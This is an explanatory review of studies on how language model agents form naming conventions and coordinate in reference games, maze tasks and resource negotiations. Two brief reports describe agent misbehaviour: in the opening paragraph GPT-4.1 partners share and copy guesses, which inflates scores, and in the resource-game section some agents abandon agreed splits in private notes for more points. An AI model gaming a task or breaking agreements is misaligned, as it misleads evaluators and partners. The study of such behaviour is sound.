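Imai and colleagues also found that part of GPT-4.1's task score came from copying. The models often revealed their guesses, and their partners then adopted them. Each player marks three photographs as common or different, and in 56 of the 150 rounds examined, both players had the same correct answers even though their sets of photographs differed. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher, out of a possible 6, in those rounds, where copying helps, while people scored less than 0.1 points higher. When the researchers warned the model against sharing guesses, its advantage in those rounds fell to about 0.3 points.

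### A conflicting result

Weeks after the basket study came out, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that pairs of agents do improve. Their agents were copies of GPT-5 at the low reasoning setting, and the items were ten tangrams. After each turn, partners learned which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had chosen, and they swapped roles. Each figure came up once in each of five blocks.

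Pairs of agents identified 56% of the figures in the first block, 86% in the second and 99% by the fourth. Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93%. But people's messages shrank from 20 words to 6, while the agents' went from 58 to 56. People mostly compared the figures to things, as in "the ice skater". The agents described arrangements of triangles and squares, and only 5% of their messages relied mainly on a comparison.

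The low starting accuracy matters more here than the 99%. If shared training were enough for two copies of one model to understand each other's descriptions, they would have done well from the first block. They did badly at first and improved as they accumulated a record of which description went with which figure. The matcher may simply have looked for the old message that most resembled the new one, which would still be a way of using a shared history, though a rather mechanical one.

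Jones and colleagues also report that the agents had twice as much lexical overlap as people by the last block. Unlike the measure in the basket study, theirs divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both descriptions. Shortening "tall round basket, dark handle" to "tall dark basket" therefore scores only 0.6, although the director has added no new words. This lowers people's scores when they shorten their descriptions and makes agents that repeat long ones look better by comparison.

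Mixed pairs of people and agents improved from 54% to only about 70%. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons and to keep its messages very short, and shorter as the game went on. Messages in its games with people were then about as short as those between two people, but accuracy improved only a little and stayed well below that of human pairs, so wordiness was not the main obstacle between people and agents. Two agents with the same instructions were both brief and accurate. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions, and that a person and a model may not share a view of the figures as two copies of a model do.

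Other models have done less well with tangrams. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but pairs of agents formed no comparable conventions.

### What a change of prompt does

The basket and tangram studies differed in their items, models, reasoning settings, feedback and roles, and in whether the earlier pictures stayed in the models' input, as they did for Jones and colleagues. Members of both teams then ran a joint experiment to find out why their results disagreed (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*). It used the baskets, lasted five rounds, and kept the earlier pictures available. Half of the 40 pairs of agents got a prompt like the one in the basket study, which asked them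 to be concise but informative. The other half were told to keep track of their descriptions and shorten them every round. In each half, ten pairs were copies of GPT-5.2 and ten were copies of GPT-5.5, the latest model at the time.

Accuracy was high in all four conditions. With the milder prompt, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 averaged 710, and their word counts fell only modestly as the game went on. The explicit orders cut these averages by 63% and 76%. Under these orders, GPT-5.5 ended up with labels like "bunny red eye", reused all of its words from round to round, and scored 97.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped to 92.5% in the last round, apparently because some of its labels, such as "dark round basket", fitted more than one basket.

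GPT-5.2's accuracy declined in the original basket study, but it does not decline every time the model plays this game. The earlier pictures may have caused the decline, but the researchers had also corrected their code and changed how the matcher saw its own board, so it is unclear which change mattered. The difference in length cannot be attributed to the instruction to shorten alone, because the two prompts also differed in output format and in the reasoning they required.

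Most of the brevity of GPT-5.5's labels came from the instruction in the explicit prompt, although the labels look a lot like conceptual pacts. People in these games start with long descriptions and shorten them as they build a history with their partner. GPT-5.5's descriptions were already short in the first round, at 59 words or about five per basket, and fell to 33 words in the last, or just under three. Only that drop of about two words per basket could have depended on shared history. A newcomer could probably find the "rect picnic" basket without having seen the earlier rounds. Zeng, Paige and colleagues also warn against assuming that the same process produces short labels in people and in models.

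### Models as overhearers

A model that only reads other people's conversations doesn't have to decide how much to say, so its performance shows more directly whether it can use a shared history to interpret a description. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the transcripts of ten pairs of people matching pictures of baskets and dogs over four rounds. The models saw thirteen pictures and had to put the ten targets in the director's order. The human matchers had made no errors.

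The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures. No open-weight model scored above 43%. Wang and colleagues did not test human overhearers, but in Schober and Clark's tangram experiment, people who heard everything scored about 80% in the first round and 90% by the fourth.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to improve consistently as they read more of a pair's conversations. This is true across all the starting points they tried, but it understates one result. When the models read from the first round on, three of the four proprietary models improved significantly on the baskets and three on the dogs, by roughly 2 to 3.5 points a round, even though the people's descriptions were getting shorter and harder for an outsider to follow. Those models were probably using some information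 from the earlier rounds, though far less than a person would.

In follow-up tests, giving GPT-4o the correct answers after each round made no significant difference. Giving it all four transcripts at once lowered its accuracy by 14 to 26 points in the later rounds. But when the researchers cut the first-round transcripts into separate descriptions and presented them one at a time, its accuracy on the dogs rose by 16 points. Much of its trouble seems to have been in keeping track of a long, messy conversation alongside a grid of pictures. Models have improved a great deal at both since GPT-4o, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

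### Ability or training

By 2024, some evidence already suggested that models understand shortened descriptions better than they produce them. Hua and Artzi tested five models in a simpler game with four photographs and a single description per turn. As a listener, GPT-4 became more accurate over the repetitions, much as people do, even though the human speakers' messages got shorter. As speakers, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus tended to write longer messages as the game went on.

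Hua and Artzi then gave the speakers increasingly explicit instructions. Telling them to give no more information than necessary helped GPT-4 and Claude somewhat. When told to make their messages shorter and shorter, all three models did so, but they kept changing the words, so the listener had to interpret a new description each time. They produced short, stable names only when the researchers also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages and to keep a name once it couldn't get any shorter. Two years later, GPT-5.5 needed nearly the same instructions. Capable models can evidently produce these names, but they don't do so without being told to.

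The most likely reason is that the models' training has not rewarded brevity. The web contains far more captions, which are written for strangers, than records of two people repeatedly naming the same object. Human raters also tend to reward longer answers. If this explanation is right, changing the training should change the behaviour without any instructions about the game.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, tried this with television scripts. They searched 2,000 scripts for things that characters mention at length and later refer to more briefly. From these they built about 11,000 pairs of continuations and trained two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the brief later mention to a repeat of the long one. They used about 10,000 more pairs to train the models to prefer the long version for first mentions,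 so that the models wouldn't use a short name before the listener could understand it.

The test was a reference game without pictures, in which the speaker had to get a listener to choose an everyday object, such as a dustpan, without using its name. Ordinary versions of Gemma and Llama failed to shorten their messages, as did GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so trouble processing images can't fully explain the results with pictures. After training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26% over six repetitions, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%. Both models also became more accurate over the repetitions. People got down to 17 characters, but 35.5% of participants kept changing their descriptions, some apparently because they thought they had to, and Hua and colleagues left them out of that figure.

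Training on examples could teach a model to imitate conventions only superficially. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru and colleagues used no examples of people shortening their descriptions. They had a speaker model, Gemma 3 12B, write four descriptions of the same target at the same point in a game, and had a listener model guess the target from each. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful description over any that was longer or had failed.

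In games with human listeners, the trained speaker's messages shrank by 41% for photographs and 29% for tangrams, while accuracy rose. By the fourth repetition, people were responding 52% faster to its messages about photographs and 35% faster to those about tangrams. When the researchers rewarded only success, messages got 7% longer over the game. Rewarding only brevity produced short messages, but a listener model did little better than chance with them.

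The training compared only descriptions from the same turn, so it never rewarded the speaker for saying less than before. Messages still got shorter, presumably because a listener who has seen the earlier turns needs fewer words, and the speaker learned to use this. This is the best evidence that what is missing is an incentive, at least in small models that learn this one game. It is weaker evidence of conceptual pacts, because no listener replaced another partway through a game.

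## Removing the shared history

Two strangers who describe the same green crown will probably both say "green" and "crown". Overlap between partners' words is therefore evidence of a shared history only if it is greater than the overlap between strangers' words. Zeng and colleagues measured overlap between rounds but did not make this comparison. To make it, researchers assemble artificial pairs from separate conversations, matching speakers who have talked about the same things but never to each other.

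### How much strangers overlap

Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, looked for chance overlap in everyday British conversation by keeping one speaker's turns in order and replacing the other speakers' turns with ones drawn at random from elsewhere in the collection. In one conversation, the real reply to "it looks a good vehicle yeah" was "it does very handy", which scored 0.14 for shared words. The random replacement, "oh we must try it it was so good grilled", scored 0.20.

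In the larger of the researchers' two collections, people repeated about 9% of words across turns, only 3 percentage points more than in the random sequences. Once the researchers controlled for repeated words, people reused the grammatical structures of the turn they were answering less often than expected by chance.

Random turns are a weak comparison, because real partners share a topic as well as a history. Duran, Paxton and Fusaroli (2019), in *ALIGN*, describe two stricter ones. The first, also used by researchers who study groups of agents, is to shuffle the turns within a conversation, but this ignores that people talk differently at the start and end of a task. The second, the default in their software, is to join the transcripts of two people who did the same task with different partners, keeping each person's turns in order. They trace this idea to a 1988 paper by Bernieri, Reznick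 and Rosenthal on "pseudointeractions", and caution that researchers haven't agreed on which comparison suits which data.

*Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (Ghaleb, Rasenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared real and artificial pairs in a reference game. Dutch speakers in 66 pairs took turns describing 16 unfamiliar objects over six rounds. A program searched for expressions that both partners had used for the same object, and discarded any that they had used for several objects. These expressions appeared in 34% of utterances in the real conversations and 14% in the artificial ones. The percentage rose from 27% in the first round to 37% in the last in the real conversations, but did not rise in the artificial ones. The objects therefore accounted for some of the shared wording, but most of it depended on the partners having talked to each other.

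### The KTH Tangrams study

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) applied this comparison to language model agents in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They are a different team from the one that tested models as overhearers. Their human data came from 42 pairs who had played a game designed for studying conceptual pacts (Shore, Androulakaki and Skantze, 2018, *KTH Tangrams*). The players sat in separate rooms, talked freely, and saw the same board of 20 coloured pieces, which had 17 different outlines. In each round, the director saw which one piece was the target, and the matcher had to click on it. After a correct choice, the players earned a point and swapped roles, and the piece moved. After a wrong choice, they lost two points and the round continued.

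The agents were copies of GPT-5, set to high reasoning and medium verbosity. The researchers had also tried Llama 3.2 Vision, which couldn't read the boards reliably, and GPT-4o, which often broke the rules. Since agents can't click, each piece had a two-letter label, which the players were not to mention until the program asked for it. Both agents had access to the earlier messages and pictures. If a director gave away the target's label, the session ended. This eventually happened with all 45 pairs, after an average of 20 rounds, while pairs of people averaged 78 rounds. All the pairs of agents were given pictures from the same human session, but started at different points in it.

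### Building an artificial pair

Suppose pair A discusses a green piece shaped like a crown in round 7 of its session. The director describes the piece, the matcher answers, and the matcher chooses correctly. The program then searches pair B's session for a matching round. Under the strictest settings, that round must have the same target, fall within one round of round 7, contain a similar number of turns and have the same outcome.

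Pair B discussed the crown in round 6, also in two turns, and again in round 8, when the matcher asked an extra question. The program gives each candidate a mismatch score:

mismatch = 1.5 × difference in round number + difference in total turns + difference in director's turns + difference in matcher's turns

Round 6 scores 1.5, because it differs only in its round number. Round 8 scores 1.5 + 1 + 0 + 1, or 3.5. The program therefore chooses round 6 and joins it with pair A's round 7 to make one round of an artificial pair. The full formula also has a term for the outcome, but it never affects this choice. If no candidate meets all the conditions, the program first relaxes the limit on turns and then the requirement that outcomes match, but it never relaxes the condition on the target.

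The program uses a less careful method to choose which two sessions to combine. It picks the session with the highest total score across all matched rounds. This favours sessions with many matching rounds, as it should, but it also favours sessions whose rounds match badly. The effect was probably small, since no two matched rounds were more than two places apart.

To measure overlap, the researchers collected the expressions that both members of a pair had used, removed very common words, and grouped the rest into lexical cores. A lexical core is a set of shared expressions with nearly the same content words. Two expressions belong together if they score at least 0.6 on this measure:

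similarity = content words in both expressions ÷ distinct content words across the two

"Green crown" and "tall green crown" share two of three words, so they score 0.67 and form one core. "Green crown" and "crown" score 0.5 and stay separate. Wang, Mishra and colleagues use cores as a rough stand-in for conceptual pacts, but acknowledge that a core doesn't guarantee that both partners understood the same thing.

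The comparison involved these conversations:

| | People, real pairs | People, artificial pairs | Agents, real pairs | Agents, artificial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 42 | 21 | 45 | 20 |
| Rounds per pair | 78.3 | 9.7 | 20.1 | 11.9 |
| Turns per round | 3.1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lexical cores per pair | 12.0 | 0.5 | 68.5 | 26.4 |

### Success and effort

People succeeded in 99.79% of rounds and agents in 95.03%. A round counted as a success if it ended with the right piece, even after wrong guesses. The agents failed 45 of their 905 rounds, one for each session, and every session ended with a director revealing a label. The failures were therefore almost certainly leaked labels, not misunderstandings. Because a session stopped at its first leak, the leak was always in the last round. This could explain why agents failed more often in later rounds, a pattern that Wang, Mishra and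 colleagues observe and connect to the greater need for shared history there.

People averaged 2.56 turns per success, and their count fell from about five early in the session to about two. Agents averaged 2.03 throughout. They could hardly have improved, because each of their successes took at least two turns, one for the director to describe the piece and one for the matcher to announce that it knew the answer. Human matchers could click without speaking, and did so in nearly a third of rounds.

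Description length is more informative. Near the end of a session, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, and agents used about 90%. The agents' sessions were shorter, with each piece being the target only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, which could explain part of the gap. But the gap was already there the second time a piece came up, when people's descriptions had shrunk from 29 words to 15 and agents' only from 72 to 69.

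### The central comparison

For each pair, the researchers calculated the share of turns that contained at least one of that pair's lexical cores. For real human partners, the share was roughly one in five. The odds of such a turn (the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 6.85 times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. If the rate for real pairs is 20%, the rate for artificial pairs is about 3.5%.

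Agents averaged 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones. The estimated odds ratio was 1.26 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.61). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so Wang, Mishra and colleagues describe the two conditions as statistically indistinguishable. They conclude that agents coordinate "without conceptual pacts", by writing descriptions detailed enough for anyone.

The secure part of this conclusion is that high overlap in wording between two copies of GPT-5 is almost no evidence of a shared history. Agents that had never exchanged a message shared nearly as much wording as partners did. Someone who looked only at the real pairs might have taken their 97.9% overlap as a sign of excellent mutual understanding.

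The results don't show that the shared history made no difference to the agents, because an interval that includes 1 doesn't establish that two conditions are equal. To do that, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how small a difference was negligible, and then find that the whole interval fell within that margin. The direction of any difference is also unclear. Most of the interval lies above 1, which would mean more overlap in the real pairs, but the simple averages show slightly less.

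### No room at the top

The bigger problem is that the measure can hardly detect a difference. Agents' turns averaged about 59 tokens (words or parts of words), while people's averaged about 7. A turn counts as shared if it contains even one core, so a long turn will nearly always count.

A simplified calculation shows how long turns can hide the effect of shared history. If each word in a turn has a 7% chance of belonging to a core, about 40% of seven-word turns and 98.6% of 59-word turns will contain at least one core word. If shared history doubles the chance for each word to 14%, the figure for short turns rises to 65%, which is easy to detect. The figure for long turns rises to 99.99%, an increase of less than 1.5 percentage points, even though history has had the same effect on word choice in both cases.

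The actual results are in this range. If artificial pairs of agents score 98.2%, even the interval's upper bound, an odds ratio of 1.61, implies only 98.9% for real pairs. When scores are this close to 100%, a substantial effect can be hard to detect.

The human result has the opposite problem, in that several features of the design probably made the difference look larger than it was:

- Real pairs played about eight times as many rounds as artificial pairs, so both partners had many more chances to use the same word at some point. Once they had, later turns containing it counted too.
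- The researchers matched people's rounds only on the outline of the piece. One person might have been describing a pink crown and the other a blue one. They matched agents on the exact piece, from the same sequence of pictures, which gave agents in artificial pairs more reason to choose the same words.
- Only 14 shared expressions turned up in all the artificial human pairs combined. The reported interval of 6.51 to 7.20 looks too narrow for so few cases.

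People's wording very probably depends on their history, because Ghaleb and colleagues found the same pattern with another set of objects. Their averages of 34% and 14% give an odds ratio of about 3.2, which is still large but less than half of 6.85.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues also used a measure with more room to show a difference. They counted how often cores occurred in each round, as a fraction of the count in that pair's busiest round. Real and artificial pairs of agents followed similar curves, with the real pairs somewhat higher in the middle rounds. The researchers take this as a sign that history contributes "only marginally". That seems fair, although the artificial pairs had shorter sessions here too, which could have produced some of the difference.

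### The reply on verbosity

Wang, Mishra and colleagues gave the agents no reason to be brief because they wanted to see whether adaptation would appear without prompting. They note that nobody told the human players to be brief either. They accept that the lack of an incentive probably explains why the agents' descriptions stayed long, but argue that it can't explain why real partners overlapped no more than artificial ones, since partners could build on their history in long descriptions as well as short ones.

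The argument is sound in principle, and it is the best reason to prefer artificial pairs to word counts. A director could write 70 words about a piece every time and still include "the one you called a boiler". But the argument requires a measure that can register such a phrase, and this one could not because it already counted nearly every turn as shared.

The human players also had more reason to be brief than the reply suggests. According to Shore and colleagues, they knew that they had 15 minutes, and the experimenters encouraged them to earn as many points as possible. Every unnecessary word left them less time to score. The agents' prompt also included the goal of scoring as many points as possible, but no time limit.

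### Controlling for length

A stronger test would start with a measure that doesn't rise just because a turn is long. *Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025) reviews 25 measures of how speakers' language comes to match and lists length among the main sources of error. It cites work on a popular 0-to-1 measure in which length alone made scores differ by up to 0.15 between utterances with about the same true level of coordination.

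Correcting for length can reverse a result. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen Llama and Gemma models take over one speaker's part in written dialogues. They could then compare each model's reply with a random utterance and with what the human speaker had said at that point. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, used some of the same replies to study grammar. The odds of repeating a grammatical pattern from the previous turn were 1.56 times as high for models trained to follow instructions as for versions without this training. But the instruction-trained models also overlapped more with unrelated turns, because their replies contained more grammatical structure in general. Among replies with equal amounts of structure, their odds were 0.60 times those of the other versions.

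In a reference game, an experimenter could sample the same number of content words from every turn and count how many the partner had already used for the piece being described. Comparing these counts between real and artificial pairs would show whether history affects word choice independently of message length. The speaker model trained in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* would be a good subject because its messages are short enough for a difference to show.

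Ghaleb and colleagues used another method that would suit agents. Before and after the game, each person privately gave every object a name of one to three words that would let their partner identify it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between partners' names rose from 0.06 to 0.43. For artificial pairs it was 0.07 after the game, no higher than before. This private test limits the length of the names without requiring agents to be brief during the game. Copies of one model might choose similar names from the start, so researchers should check whether similarity increases more between real partners than between artificial ones.

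### Swapping partners and histories

Artificial pairs are put together after the game, so their members never have to understand each other. An experimenter learns more by changing partners during the game and checking whether the matcher still finds the right piece.

A new human partner automatically brings a different history, but a new agent's history depends on what the program puts into its input. A fresh copy of GPT-5 that receives the complete record of the old matcher's game is effectively the old matcher, so nothing should change. To remove the shared history, the experimenter has to bring in a matcher from another session, along with that session's record, at the same round. If the original pair relied on names they had invented, the newcomer should make more mistakes. A director that learns of the change should also go back to fuller descriptions, as people do.

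There is evidence that models can use such a history when interpreting descriptions. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and Boyce (2025) gave people and open models individual trials from repeated reference games, and varied how much of the earlier game they saw, in what order, and whether it was relevant. With relevant history, the models' accuracy rose sharply over the trials. An agent may therefore depend on its history as a matcher even if its wording as a director doesn't show it.

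Deleting the history is simpler, but the result is harder to interpret. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of models answering questions about videos, removing a model's own earlier replies improved the average accuracy of all six models tested. Wrong earlier replies pulled later answers towards the same errors. Deletion also shortens the input, which could itself change accuracy. In a reference game, it would be better to replace the history with another pair's discussion of the same pieces, at about the same length.

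The experimenter could also alter the history, for example by swapping the names of two pieces throughout the record. If both agents receive the altered record and then use the swapped names, they are relying on the record and not just on what the pieces look like. If only the matcher receives it and the pair starts to confuse those two pieces, their earlier success depended on having the same history. This works best with short or arbitrary names, because a matcher can check a full description against the picture.

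Finally, the two agents should be different models. All the agents in the KTH Tangrams study were copies of GPT-5, so even an artificial pair shared everything except the conversation. If one model directs and a different one matches, and the experimenter builds artificial pairs from the same two models, any extra overlap between real partners would be harder to attribute to a common style. The experimenter would still need to examine the matcher's choices, because agents can come to sound alike without agreeing on anything. In the long conversations analysed in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), consecutive turns shared more and more wording, while their similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell.

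## Tasks that divide the information between agents

In the KTH Tangrams study, both players saw the same board, and the director only had to tell the matcher which piece was the target. In a split-information task, each agent has only part of what the pair needs, so both have to share information. For example, one agent might see half of a map and its partner the other half. If neither half is enough to find the route, a pair that finds it has either exchanged some information or guessed correctly.

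A pair may also fail because the model is bad at mazes. Researchers check for this with a solo baseline, the score of one agent given the whole task and all the information. Suppose one agent solves 95% of mazes alone, while two copies with half a map each solve 60%. The 35-point drop must come from something that dividing the task introduced. That could be misunderstanding, but it could also be longer conversations or rules about taking turns.

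Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, define the tax as this difference and list what a task needs to measure it meaningfully. One agent with all the information should nearly always succeed, neither part of the information should be enough alone, and a program should be able to check the answer. The same content should also allow several equally good descriptions, so that the partners have to agree on one. They built 32 such tasks and tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When two copies of a model had to work together, the weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success rate, and stronger models lost less.

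### The maze experiment

Sun and colleagues took most of these rules from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 models on 6×6 mazes. Each agent received a text map with about half of the cells replaced by question marks, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could make only one move at a time and had to agree on each one. Their messages had no set format apart from a phrase to announce that they had finished, so they had to work out how to refer to a cell. GPT-4.1 then extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and a program checked it under many possible coordinate systems.

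The experiment had three conditions:

- one agent saw the full maze;
- one agent saw both half-maps and had to combine them;
- two copies of the same model saw one half-map each and talked for up to 50 turns.

The middle condition is useful because combining two partial maps is a skill in itself, and about a third of the models did significantly worse at it than with a full map. Nearly all the models did worse than in the middle condition when a second copy of the model held the other half of the map.

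Pairs earned partial credit for getting close to the goal:

score = (length of the shortest route − distance left to the goal) ÷ length of the shortest route

If the shortest route is eight steps and the pair stops two steps short, it scores 6/8, or 0.75. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88 and reached the goal in 66% of runs. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39 but reached the goal in only 1% of runs, so the partial credit makes the weaker model look better than it was.

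GPT-5 scored 0.99 when paired with itself, and Davidson and colleagues attribute its few failures to the grading program. It also lost very little on 8×8 and 10×10 mazes. Most 2025 models had a collaboration gap on this task, but the best did not.

### One label for two cells

Two agents can appear to cooperate well while going wrong, as a conversation between two copies of xAI's Grok 3 shows. Both agents started at (1,1). The first wrote coordinates as row, then column, without saying so, while the second listed the cells on its own map as column, then row.

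| Cell | On the first agent's map | On the second agent's map | First agent's label | Second agent's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | clear | hidden | (1,2) | (2,1) |
| Below the start | hidden | wall | (2,1) | (1,2) |

The first agent suggested moving right to (1,2), which was a good move. The second agent had a wall listed at (1,2), so it objected and suggested moving down to (2,1) instead, even though its own map showed a wall there. The first agent had listed (2,1) as clear, although its map did not show what was there.

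The positions both agents had stated, (1,1) for the start and (5,5) for the goal, did not expose the mix-up because they read the same in either order. The second agent's objection should have exposed it. The first agent could see that (1,2) was clear, but its partner had just reported a wall there. Both maps showed the same maze, so one of the agents had to be misreading something. The first agent noticed the contradiction, but it apologised for its suggestion and accepted that the cell was a wall when it should have started a repair.

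In one game, o3's opening message stated that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, listed every cell on its map, and included questions about two particular hidden cells and its partner's location. GPT-4.1-mini's opening message, by comparison, explained a few of the symbols and suggested that the agents describe what they could see near the start.

### The first message

When o3 and GPT-4.1-mini played together, they averaged 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. As the stronger model, o3 could reject a bad move in either case, but it tended to copy its partner's style. In one game, GPT-4.1-mini opened by suggesting a move to the right. o3 agreed, named the next cell by row and column, and proposed another move to the right, but did not lay out its map as it had when it spoke first.

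To test whether grounding correlated with success more generally, Davidson and colleagues had two models annotate 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. Each agent could earn one point for aligning on the start and goal, one for sharing its map and one for trying to merge the maps. The pair earned two more points if it merged the maps at the outset, or one if it did so gradually. The grounding score is the total divided by the maximum of eight. Across the pairings, its correlation with the maze score was 0.69.

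This correlation doesn't show that grounding caused the success. Stronger models share their maps more often, but they also plan routes and track positions better. Davidson and colleagues controlled for model strength, but they sorted the models themselves into only three broad levels. They acknowledge that a moderately strong unmeasured factor could weaken the result. The annotating models also read whole conversations, so a successful ending could have made the earlier exchanges look better coordinated.

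The experiment with opening messages is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the opening themselves. They let o3 begin a game with a weaker model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. A single message from o3 raised scores substantially for both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half of the maze by then, so it couldn't have given away the solution. In the reverse experiment, two copies of the weaker model started the game and o3 replaced one of them. The later o3 joined, the less it helped.

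The opening message therefore made a difference, but it is less clear which part of it mattered. o3's message established a coordinate system and also included half of the map in a tidy form. To separate these effects, an experimenter could give the weaker agents the coordinate system without the map, or the map in a notation that still needed explaining.

The gap may also have causes other than trouble with communication. A solo agent wrote out a whole route and could then revise it, while a pair had to agree on each step and keep track of its position. The prompts in every condition also told the agents that they were being timed and should hurry. This is strange in a study of grounding, because checking what a partner means takes extra messages.

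### When partners want different things

Unlike agents in a maze, which share a goal, the pairs that Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* had goals that could conflict. Two agents buy from a common stock of resources, such as wood and stone, to complete private projects. A project might require three wood and two stone and earn 50 points. In each round, the agents send up to five messages each and then submit their purchases simultaneously. If together they request more of any resource than the stock holds, both get nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, with copies of themselves and with each other.

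The researchers varied how far the agents' goals were compatible:

compatibility = best possible joint score ÷ sum of the best scores each agent could get on its own

If each agent could earn 100 points on its own and the best joint plan earns 160, compatibility is 0.8. The games used values of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. As a solo baseline, Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that every model had solved alone with full information. Each model had one attempt, so this shows that it could solve the scenario, but not how reliably.

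Pairs of identical models found the best joint plan more often when they could exchange messages. When their goals were least compatible, they found it in 33% of rounds with messages and 7.5% without. With fully compatible goals, the figures were 70% and 40%. Yao and colleagues trace the remaining failures to four problems.

The first is the loss of shared history. In half of the games, the program erased one agent's memory after each round, so its partner was in effect working with a new agent. This is close to the partner swap that would test for conceptual pacts. In these games, Qwen found the best plan 7.7 percentage points less often and GPT-5 mini 6.3 points less often. Claude did slightly better, perhaps because it usually kept talking until it ran out of turns.

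Keeping the history also made pairs stick to plans that were merely adequate. When a pair had scored some points but missed the best plan, it repeated exactly the same purchases in 41% of cases if both agents remembered the previous round, and in 16% if one had forgotten it. The difference was largest for Qwen with fully compatible goals, at 31 of 51 cases against 5 of 24. These samples are small, but they show that accumulated context can do harm. Shared understanding also may not be enough to improve results, because two agents that keep repeating a mediocre plan may understand each other well.

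Agents also divided resources equally without finding out what each needed. The two agents requested the same amount of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and in about half of those rounds they missed a better plan.

Finally, agents agreed on a plan and then didn't follow it. A model acting as judge found abandoned agreements in 42% of the rounds in which a pair asked for too much. In some cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new one in its private notes without mentioning its own proposal. Yao and colleagues call this a failure of referential binding, meaning that the agent didn't connect the resources it was now buying with what it had promised. Some agents, however, switched to a plan that earned them more, so they may have understood their promise and knowingly broken it. Pairs asked for too much in 25% of rounds at the lowest compatibility and 7% at the highest, which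 fits either explanation. Yao and colleagues leave distinguishing between the two explanations to future work.

In tests with Qwen and GPT-5 mini, the researchers showed both agents all the projects before they talked, to find out how much of the trouble came from missing information. Wasteful equal splits fell from 5% of rounds to 1.7%, but the agents repeated inadequate plans twice as often and found the best plan about as often as before (50%, compared with 53%).

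Pairs of different models did better than pairs of copies when goals conflicted. When the goals were least compatible, Claude and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the best possible joint score, compared with 64% and 68% when each was paired with a copy of itself. But in the basket game, copies of one model did much better than mixed pairs. Shared training may help agents interpret descriptions but also make them more likely to compete for the same resources.

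*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) fixed the total length of a conversation and varied the number of turns. Models generally failed to improve with more turns and often got worse.

### Separating information from discussion

A solo agent lacks a partner as well as having more information, so comparing it with a group changes two things at once. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, separated them by adding groups in which every agent had all the information and could still discuss the problem. The full study has 180 problems in planning menus and allocating tasks, and covers seven models with their built-in reasoning turned off. Four of these models took part in the extra condition, on problems in which a leader and two workers divide up jobs. These are the results without calculation tools, as percentages of the best possible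 score:

| Model | Group, divided information | One agent, full information | Group, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

GLM-4.7 has no collaboration gap on the usual comparison, because a group with divided information did as well as one agent with all of it. Dividing the information lowered the group's score by 19 points, but discussion added 21, so the two effects almost cancelled out. A small gap can therefore hide a serious problem in sharing information. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap is negative, so the solo score is not always an upper limit on the group's score.

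Wang, Yang and colleagues credit discussion with letting agents reflect and correct errors. But their solo agent had to answer in one round, and it might have caught some of the same errors if it could have reread its work. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both let their solo agents revise their answers.

### Changing what each partner can see and do

Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, divided abilities as well as information. They gave pairs of GPT-4o four puzzles, with 100 conversations for each:

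| Puzzle | What the agents have to combine | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Picture comparison | Each sees a version of a scene with different objects missing | 80% |
| Grid | Both see the board, but one can place only crosses and the other only circles | 73% |
| Map | One sees the map and the other can move | 55% |
| Tangrams | One sees the target sequence and the other can place the figures | 34% |

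The pairs did worst when one agent had to see and the other had to act. But GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often misread the pictures, and the study has no solo baseline, so some of the tangram failures may have had little to do with collaboration.

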